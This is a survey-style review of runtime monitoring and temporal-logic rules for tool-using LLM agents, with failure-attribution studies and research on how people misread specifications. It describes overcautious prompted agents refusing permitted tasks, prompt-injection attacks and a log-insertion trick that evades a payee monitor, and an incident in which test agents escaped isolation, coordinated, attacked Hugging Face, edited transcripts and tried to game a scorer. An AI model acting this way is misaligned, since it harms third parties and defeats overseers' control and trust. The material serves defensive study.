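In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, a system that states each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies a valid refund limit and guarantee that the agent never exceeds it. If a refund goes wrong, the report can then show whether the agent made a bad decision or received bad information.

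Suppose the agent has approval for refunds of up to $42 and proposes one of $50. ContrAgent runs a few exact tests on the call, such as whether the tool is `refund` and whether the amount is at most 42, and updates the contract's formula by progression. It blocks the refund and returns a message explaining why. The contracts use linear temporal logic (LTL) for finite traces, so the system can also find obligations that are still unmet when a session ends.

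The main experiment used SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to follow the written procedures of a bank, a hotel and five other organisations. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given 40 tasks per organisation. "Success" is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden requests that were blocked.

| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
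|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The agent in the first row didn't have the rules, so its 32% isn't evidence of disobedience. The prompted agent is the fairer comparison. It was safe but overcautious, and this problem grew with the number of rules. On permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, its success rate fell to 18%, while with contracts the rate stayed at 77% or above. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached 45% safety with the procedure in its prompt and 98% with the contracts.

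The contracts kept success high partly because the agent could try again after being blocked. In the healthcare tasks, it sometimes didn't try again, and success fell from 90% to 83%.

These results are circular in the same way as Agent-C's, but less so. The benchmark uses its written procedures to determine which requests are forbidden, and Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the same procedures. The experiment is a good test of enforcement when the rules are complete and explicit, but real policies seldom are. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

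### Two runs with the same answer

Benchmarks usually score an agent by its final answer or by the final state of a database, which leaves out how the agent reached that result. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example in which two runs of an agent correctly answer the same question about a program's code. In the first, the agent uses tools to search the code, read a file and find the relevant lines. In the second, it answers without using any of these tools, presumably from memory.

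The first run satisfies three rules that the second breaks: the agent must search before answering, it must read a file, and every name in its answer must appear in some tool's output. If someone had renamed the function the day before, the second agent would have given a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

To find out how common this is, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 public Python projects. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but each of those answers included at least one name that appeared in no tool's output. With a strict instruction to answer only from retrieved evidence, just 3.7% of its answers satisfied the third rule. Most of those were refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they name nothing that needs support.

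They also compared the rule with a language-model judge that read the whole run. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance because both classified most answers as unsupported. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers as supported and the rule accepted 20.9%, so a name can appear in a tool's output without the output supporting what the agent claims about it.

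ContrAgent found a similar gap between reaching the right result and following the rules in recorded runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on each of those tasks. Nearly all the successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues count that breach like any other, though few customers would mind it.

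### When blocking makes things worse

AgentLTL weights each rule by importance. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, from 0 to 1. The same rules can score a finished run or check each tool call before it runs. Elkoussy and Perez tested both uses on 12 kinds of task, some of which need 50 calls, with made-up arithmetic tools. The tools have names like `tool_a`, so a model can't answer from memory.

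In the block-and-warn setting, the system blocks a forbidden call and explains why, but allows the call if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. In the soft-block setting, a run ends after three breaches of the same rule. Each model had 360 runs per setting. The first two columns come from the runs without enforcement.

| Model | Correct answers | Order checks passed | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block |
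|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 33% | 11% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% | 29% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 69% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56% | 12% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 62% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 15% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 45% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

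Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Soft-block gave three of them their lowest score, because an agent can't recover from a mistake after the system has ended its run. Ending a run can also do damage outside a benchmark. If the system ends the run after the shop's agent has charged a customer's card, the customer has paid for a kettle she won't receive.

Every model, including those from 2026, did worst on the overall order of calls. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of answers right while passing only 15% of the order checks, so it is unclear how much the order mattered. The rules came from one reference solution per task. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many failures arise when a model makes several calls at once instead of in sequence. This may be harmless for arithmetic, but it wouldn't be if one call requested approval for a payment and another made the payment.

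The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward based partly on its compliance score. Its share of correct answers on the benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. It also improved on unfamiliar kinds of task, so it had learned more than particular sequences. A company that trains its agent this way would need to audit it with other rules, since the agent has already been trained on these.

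### Proving a plan before running it

A gate that checks one tool call at a time can stop a task halfway through. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer proposes checking the whole plan first. The language model writes its plan as a program, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, and must supply a proof that the program follows the policy. No tool runs until a checker has accepted the proof. This approach applies proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend, to a single request.

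For the kettle, the plan might be a program that queries the payment service, ships if the reply is "confirmed", and otherwise writes to the customer. A checker can verify from the code alone that the program never ships the kettle without confirmation. The plan is also fixed before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so instructions an attacker has hidden in them can't add a step.

Planning in advance is difficult because agents often have to read something before they know what to do. A customer's complaint may call for a refund, a replacement or an apology, and a plan written in advance needs a branch for each. If the agent plans again after reading the complaint, any text an attacker has put in it can influence the new plan, and the protection then depends entirely on the policy. The proof also relies on a correct description of each tool. Meijer argues for a design but gives no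 success rates or running times to compare with the others.

The designs compare as follows. The added times come from different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of cost.

| Design | What it reads | When it acts | What it guarantees | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC with interventions | Text, labelled by a language model | When sampled continuations contain too many breaches | No guarantee, but fewer breaches in tests | Not reported |
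| AgentSpec | The proposed call and its context | Before the call | No formal guarantee, according to Kamath and colleagues | 23% |
| Agent-C | Calls, arguments, results and database facts | While the model writes the call | No approved call makes a breach unavoidable | 44% |
| AgentLTL | Calls, arguments and results | Before the call or after the run | The same run always gets the same score | Not reported |
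| Temporal contracts | Calls, results, messages, permissions and counts | Before the call and when a result arrives | A reported breach is real, though the report may come late | 7% |
| Proof before action | The whole plan | Before the first call | No path through the plan breaks the policy, if the tools behave as described | Not reported |

### Harms that no rule mentions

These guarantees cover only written rules, and in most of the experiments the people testing the system helped produce those rules. Alamdari and colleagues took the rules for Trucks from the planning competition but wrote the rules for TextWorld and ScienceWorld themselves. Elkoussy and Perez generated theirs from reference solutions. The experiments also use only a few kinds of environment, namely text games, arithmetic tools and simulated customer service, where nearly every important event is a clearly named tool call.

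The zero-harm result for Agent-C also depends on how harm was defined. Kamath and colleagues wrote the 34 adversarial tasks and listed the sequences of calls that count as harmful in each. An agent that insulted a customer or gave her false advice about her rights would have scored zero for harm, because neither involves a listed call. Xiao and colleagues met the same limit when they used contracts to classify 571 recorded conversations with agents as safe or unsafe. They flagged 87% of the unsafe conversations. The rest were unsafe because of what the agent's words meant rather than the order of its actions.

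A shop could add rules as it discovers new harms, but each rule would come only after an incident. A better experiment would have one team write the rules for an agent and a second team, which hasn't read them, try to make the agent cause harm. The share of successful attacks that broke no rule would measure how much the rules leave out.

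## What recorded runs and incident logs show

Most of these experiments tested rules in settings that the experimenters had built or chosen for the purpose. With recorded runs, researchers can instead test rules on logs that other people collected for other reasons. Logs can also help people find the cause of a failure that nobody had written a rule against, though both uses depend on what the log contains.

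### Five rules applied to old attacks

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection. An agent handles office work, bank accounts, travel bookings or a Slack workspace for a user, while an attacker plants instructions in the emails and other texts it reads. The developers published thousands of logs from these runs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed them through a monitor without running any agent. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a risky kind of action:

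- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- paying or transferring money
- sending or sharing data
- operating a device or changing its settings

The rules use metric first-order temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also refer to particular objects and to time limits. The rule about deletion is roughly

`G ∀a (delete(a) → O approved(a))`

where `∀a` means "for every a" and `O` means "at this step or an earlier one". The labelling function is a list of keywords. A tool counts as a deletion if its name contains "delete", "purge" or a similar word, and as an approval if its name contains a word such as "confirm".

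The main test used runs of GPT-4o without any defence. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 70.1% of these successful attacks. It also raised an alarm in 29.3% of 123 runs without an attack.

| Setting | Alarms on successful attacks | Alarms on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
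| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

With only 123 harmless runs, the true rate at which the monitor flags harmless runs could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Even 22% is far too high for a system that blocks actions automatically. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the monitor would, at the measured rates, raise more than 400 false alarms for each attack it caught. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend the rules only for selecting runs for a person to review. That person would still spend most of their time on harmless runs.

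In 52% of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. That might leave time to intervene, but the rules also fire on ordinary actions, so some of these early alarms may have been triggered by the user's own task.

### Paying a bill and paying a thief

In the banking runs, the monitor caught nearly every successful attack, but it also raised an alarm in 19 of the 24 harmless runs.

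In AgentDojo, the user sends exactly one message per run, at the start, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. The user never gets a chance to approve a proposed payment, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools is for approvals. The rule "no payment without earlier approval" therefore has the same effect as "no payments". It flags a bill payment the user asked for as well as a payment an attacker tricked the agent into making. A list of risky actions would give the same verdicts without temporal logic.

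The definition of approval is part of the problem. Most people would count a customer's request to pay a bill as permission to pay it, but the labelling function used only tool names.

A more specific rule did better. In one harmless run, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier whose account number is among them. In an attacked run it makes the same three calls, but the money goes to an account number that appeared only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that raises an alarm only if the payee has never appeared in the account's own data:

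`G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

The general payment rule alone raised an alarm in 11 of 25 harmless banking runs, and the new rule did so in 6. (The two counts of harmless runs differ because one analysis left out a run without tool calls.) Detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. This kind of rule justifies a temporal logic, since whether a transfer is acceptable depends on what happened earlier. However, one harmless run in four is still a lot of false alarms, and paying a new plumber, for example, will cause one.

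### Attacks built from harmless steps

STAC is a collection of 483 attacks in which every tool call before the last looks harmless. The five general rules caught the final step in 347 of them, or 71.8%. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how often the rules fire on harmless runs. Most or all of the 136 missed attacks ended in an action that none of the five rules covers, such as changing a calendar entry.

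Four monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, found the same 347 violations. They are therefore very unlikely to have evaluated the formulas incorrectly, and any remaining mistakes must come from the rules or the labels.

The keywords mislabelled some tools. The keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched `invite_user_to_slack`, so the monitor treated an invitation to Slack as approval for everything that followed. Some tools that only look up transactions were labelled as payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign firing from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrected keywords exactly matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools.

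A correct keyword match can still give the wrong result. One STAC attack consists of a search, a read, a call to `confirm_for_deletion` and a deletion. The monitor raised no alert because it counted the third call as an approval, even though the record didn't include who had confirmed or what they had confirmed. Agent-C has the same weakness when it relies on an agent to record the customer's consent.

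The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records, like the conversations that ContrAgent's contracts missed, were harmful because of what the text meant. For example, some gave bad advice or false information.

### Where approvals do appear

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contained an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks did. Kekatos and colleagues then looked for approvals in the users' own words and found permission before the harmful step in 0.6% of the STAC attacks.

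They also examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to ask before they change anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before such a change. Approvals are common in agent logs, then, when the user is present and the agent has to ask. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so we can't use it to measure how many the rules would catch. A dataset that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be a much fairer test of rules about history.

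The three attack collections record the order of events but not their times, so they can't be used to check a rule such as "share this file only if the owner consented in the last 24 hours". The researchers wrote their own logs to demonstrate such rules, and the monitor correctly accepted a 12-hour-old consent and rejected a 48-hour-old one. This test shows that the logic can express such rules, but it doesn't measure how often agents break them.

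### Who wrote the history?

The payee rule relies on the account's history, and an attacker may be able to add to it. Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line into each flagged run to make the attacker's account look like an entry in the user's records. This removed the alarm in 94% of the flagged banking runs. In office work, where a similar rule checks email recipients, it removed 99% of the alarms.

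The fix was to trust a payee only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup that the agent itself had requested. None of the planted lines got past the new rule. On logs without planted lines, it caught the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms as the old rule, so a company that tested only on such logs would have no reason to prefer the safer version. The fix doesn't help if an attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

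### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a log should have twelve fields. For a shipment by the shop's agent, they might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 14:32 on 3 March |
| `actor` | The sales agent |
| `tool` | The shipping tool |
| `action` | Ship |
| `object` | Order 5120, one kettle |
| `recipient` | The customer's address |
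| `source` | The order database, which supplied the address |
| `approval_id` | The number of the approval for this order |
| `session_id` | The number of this conversation |
| `state_before` | Paid |
| `state_after` | Shipped |
| `trust_domain` | Company system, as opposed to text from a message |

The existing collections record the tool and the action, and some records also identify the object or recipient. They lack real timestamps, approval and session numbers, the states before and after the action, and the trust domain.

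With all twelve fields, the shop could require that each approval match the order it was for and be less than a day old. It could also refuse addresses that came from a message. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the fields are easy to record because the software running the agent has the information when it makes the call.

This is convincing for the time and the tool, but less so for the approval. If a customer writes "fine, I suppose", somebody has to decide whether that approves a $50 refund before the approval can be given a number. The labelling function then runs when the log is written instead of when the monitor reads it, and it can make the same mistakes. Having the customer press a button to approve the refund would avoid most of them.

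### Types of failure

A monitor finds breaches of rules that people have already written, but developers often want to know why an agent failed at its task. This is especially hard to work out in multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task and send each other messages. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for such systems, reports that failed runs often finish without any error message.

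Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 traces from seven such systems. Six experts first read about 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong. From these notes they developed a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 types of failure in three categories:

- poor system design, such as agents that repeat steps (15.7%) or don't notice that the task is finished (12.4%)
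- misalignment between agents, such as one that withholds information another needs
- poor checking of the result, such as stopping too early

Three experts labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's model o1 then labelled the full set. Measured against the experts' labels, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 17% of its labels were wrong. The percentages for each failure type are therefore estimates based on imperfect labels. The systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so the proportions may differ for newer models.

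The taxonomy can lead to new rules. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, the agent playing the product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success. A monitor could easily check this rule, written `¬end W ceo_agrees` in LTL, but people had to read the logs to discover that it would help.

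A type of error can be common in failed runs without causing them to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate technical faults. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Repetition may be part of how an agent explores a problem. Testing whether it causes failures requires comparing failed runs with successful ones, which a collection of failures alone doesn't allow.

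Elkoussy and Perez object that MAST needs a language model to reach its verdicts, whereas their own compliance score does not. But their score measures only departures from a procedure that somebody has already specified, so it would have revealed the problem in ChatDev only if the procedure gave the chief executive the final say.

### Which step caused the failure?

Other researchers study which step made a particular run fail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Experts marked the decisive step in each run, meaning the earliest point at which failure became inevitable.

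This definition considers each agent's role. Suppose the shop has a second agent that checks payments before anything ships. If the sales agent misreads "pending" as "confirmed" and the checking agent misses the error, the decisive step is the failed check, because the shop could still have recovered until then. A developer who wanted to know why the sales agent misread the reply would choose an earlier step.

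Language models then tried to identify the step and the responsible component, which is an agent or a part of one. They did this with different amounts of information:

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace, with the option to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

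Without seeing an agent's inputs, a reader can't tell whether its message was a sensible response to bad information. An older benchmark, Who&When, contains only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its 184 failures. A company that rents an agent and sees only its replies has the same difficulty.

The models in these tests also had the correct answer to the task. Without it, their accuracy with the full trace fell from 30% to 26%. Someone investigating a new failure may not have the correct answer.

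Rerunning the system from a suspected step is the most direct way to test a cause, so it is a little surprising that this raised accuracy by only three percentage points. One reason may be that the method reruns only steps a model has already flagged.

Poor models don't fully explain the low scores, because the experts disagreed too. Before discussing their answers, the experts' agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts also disagreed about which step had caused a failure, and models' repeated answers varied in a similar way. Winikoff had the same problem explaining the actions of programmed agents.

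*DeFA* (2026) deals with this by accepting several answers for some failures and reporting how often a method comes within one or three steps of an accepted answer. An answer three steps away is often good enough for a developer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it's less useful for deciding whether the customer, the shop or the model's supplier should pay for the kettle.

Another solution is to create failures whose cause is beyond dispute. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a system whose developers trained a small model partly on runs in which they had inserted a fault. However, inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

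### The Hugging Face incident

These benchmarks contain a few hundred runs with one failure each. An investigation in August 2026 was much larger. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, many of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

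Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the logs. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and a copy of the agents' shared message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs how the message board began on 8 July, how a few agents came to coordinate hundreds of others, and how the attack started three days later. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it, a motive that a list of broken rules would not have revealed.

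The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no `timestamp` field for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action occurred. They worked from moments when an agent happened to see the current time and spaced the steps in between evenly. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls as a check, and most of the estimates were quite accurate.

Missing transcripts were a more serious problem. During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages, identified only the likely agent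 for six, and could not explain the remaining one.

The investigators could tell how much was missing from the transcripts only because the board was a second record of the same events. They estimate that the final set of transcripts contains a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts end too early. The agents also exchanged a small share of their messages elsewhere.

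Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined. A log is better evidence if a separate system writes it and the agent can't change it.

The transcripts also included the agents' written reasoning, which is useful evidence about motives but may be incomplete or differ from what led to an action.

### Logs too long for people to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

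The AI readers made mistakes that took time to notice. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its behaviour seem more innocent than it was. When they searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, they returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. (None of those agents actually alerted anyone.)

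GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They say they couldn't have done an investigation of this size in the time they had without AI readers.

Exact rules could have done part of this work. Once OpenAI knew where the message board was, a simple text search found 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used it. That search takes little compute and is a fairly reliable labelling function for the proposition `used_board`. A monitor with the rule `G ¬used_board` could then have reported each new agent that joined, but nobody could have written this rule before learning that the board existed. Other questions, such as whether an agent understood that the attack was forbidden, required a person or a model to interpret the text.

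OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It set the period covered, agreed the questions with the investigators, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praise its openness. But they could investigate because OpenAI had agreed to it, and another company might refuse or might not have kept the logs.

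### Duties to keep a record

Aircraft have to carry flight recorders, and official investigators examine them after an accident. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the same for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Their device would continuously record a robot's sensor data, its actions, and relevant information about its internal state, including its decisions.

If a care robot doesn't call for help when the person it looks after falls, the recording could show whether its sensors missed the fall or detected it and the robot decided not to call. For a programmed robot, the log could include the belief and the plan behind that decision, as it does for BDI agents. If a neural network makes the decision, the recorder can store its inputs and outputs, but these may not explain the choice. Investigators could still rerun the network on the recorded inputs if the manufacturer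 has kept the same version.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor a system after its sale and oversee its use. Companies that supply or use a high-risk system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

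For most systems, the Act doesn't list what a log must contain, so companies have to decide which events are relevant. Two logs could both be lawful even though only one contains the approvals needed to check a rule about payments. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must include at least the start and end time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

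These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Even then, the shop's kettle-selling agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require the shop to log its tool calls. The shop would still have good reasons to log them, such as settling a dispute with a customer over an unpaid order. But the logs would contain names, addresses and private conversations, and data-protection law limits how much of that the shop may keep and for how long. A record with the twelve fields could leave out most of the conversation and still show whether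 the agent had shipped before payment, but it would be much less useful for finding out why.

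## Studies of people reading and writing specifications

Somebody has to decide whether the shop's rules are the right ones, however complete its logs are. People who recommend formal specifications often claim that humans can read them and so understand what a system will do. A few researchers have tested this claim by asking people to read specifications and judge what they allow.

### A game of capture the flag

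Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, recruited 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and from research groups in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification of how the blue team would move. Blue has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. The participant chose one of three answers:

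- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Here is an invented item of the same kind. Blue starts at column 1, row 3, and moves one square per step. Column 1 is its home. The flag is at column 6, row 3, and a red player stands in the way at column 4, row 3. Blue wins if it reaches the flag and then returns to column 1 without ever entering the red player's square. The specification is

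`F[0,20](x = 6 ∧ y = 3) ∧ F[0,20](x = 1) ∧ G[0,20] ¬(x = 4 ∧ y = 3)`

The brackets limit each operator to steps 0 to 20. Within that time, blue must at some point be on the flag's square, must at some point be in its home column, and must never be on the red player's square. A reader can easily imagine a winning plan that satisfies this, in which blue walks round the red player, takes the flag and goes home.

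The correct answer is nevertheless the third one. Blue is in its home column at step 0, so it meets the second requirement before it has moved. A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the whole specification and loses. To fix this, the author has to put the return inside the first condition:

`F[0,10](x = 6 ∧ y = 3 ∧ F[0,10](x = 1)) ∧ G[0,20] ¬(x = 4 ∧ y = 3)`

The inner interval now starts when blue is at the flag, so the trip home has to come after that. If the original specification had given blue only four steps to reach the flag, no plan could have satisfied it, because the flag is five columns away.

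### Readers who say yes

The participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%.

Participants' errors were mostly in accepting invalid specifications. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader who did this would get the invented item wrong. In a safety review, accepting an invalid specification is worse than rejecting a valid one, because the reviewer approves a rule that permits the harm.

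The participants' confidence was little help in identifying the mistakes. On average, they were slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Familiarity correlated only weakly with better scores (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants rated their own familiarity, and the researchers lowered the rating if a participant's explanation showed a misunderstanding of the term. The correlation doesn't show how much a training course would help, because people who choose to study formal methods may already have been better at such puzzles.

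Participants saw the specifications in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree, which many researchers consider inherently readable. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format had no significant effect on how often they were right.

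The invented item suggests a reason. Its English translation says that blue must be at the flag at some time and at home at some time, which, like the formula, doesn't specify the order of the two events. The translation will help a reader who can't remember what `F` means, but not one who overlooks step 0.

### Twenty-five papers and no outside readers

Siu and colleagues also checked what evidence other researchers had offered. They searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Only three of these cited any social science to support their approach, and none had tested its specifications on people other than its authors.

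A single query in one database will miss some papers, including any that use "readable" or "understandable" for the same idea. Even so, 25 out of 25 is striking for a claim that often appears in titles and abstracts. Siu and colleagues recommend that researchers stop calling formal specifications inherently interpretable. Their experiment supports that advice, at least where "interpretable" means that people can predict what a rule allows.

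### Readers trained in the notation

Experiments on trained readers began in the 1990s with Z, a language for specifying software in terms of sets and logic. Siu and colleagues summarise several studies in which Rick Vinter and others tested computer scientists who knew Z. These readers often used shortcuts from everyday language instead of reasoning from the logic, especially when a specification mentioned familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

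One of these shortcuts is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the words of the rule. Suppose an auditor has to find breaches of "if an order shipped, it was paid for". Because the rule mentions shipping and payment, the auditor may check the shipped orders and the paid ones. But a paid order can't break this rule, so the auditor should check the unpaid orders instead of the paid ones.

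Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) reported better results from students on a course about specification. The students were right about Z's symbols 89% of the time, about logical implications 79% of the time and about incomplete operations 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues object that the highest figure is for recognising symbols, which mostly depends on memory.

The largest body of evidence on LTL began after two researchers heard a roboticist introduce the logic incorrectly in a lecture. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed the error. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then surveyed students and researchers over two years for *Little Tricky Logic*. They used the answers of 90 students to find questions that exposed misunderstandings, and gave the best of these to three further groups. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

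| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble. Comparing the columns is more informative, and it shows that writing formulas was clearly harder than reading them. The researchers did better than the students at both.

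The most common mistake in writing was leaving out "always". A person asked for a rule that every invoice is eventually paid might write `invoice → F paid`, which applies only to an invoice at the first step. People reading specifications had the most difficulty with "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 believed at some point that `x U y` holds even if y never happens. Several trained people could therefore approve a shop's rule `¬ship U paid` while all thinking it means `¬ship W paid`.

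In a third kind of question, participants saw a formula and a single trace and had to decide whether the trace satisfied the formula. The 57 students gave 513 answers, 64 of which revealed a known misconception, compared with 4 of the researchers' 116. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people had more trouble recognising that a trace broke a formula than that it satisfied one, a sign of the bias they had seen in the game.

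In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the surveys to the finite-trace version of the logic and again found that experts made mistakes.

The same group has turned its catalogue of mistakes into an online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. When a learner picks a wrong option, the tutor shows a trace that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. A missing "always" was again the most common problem.

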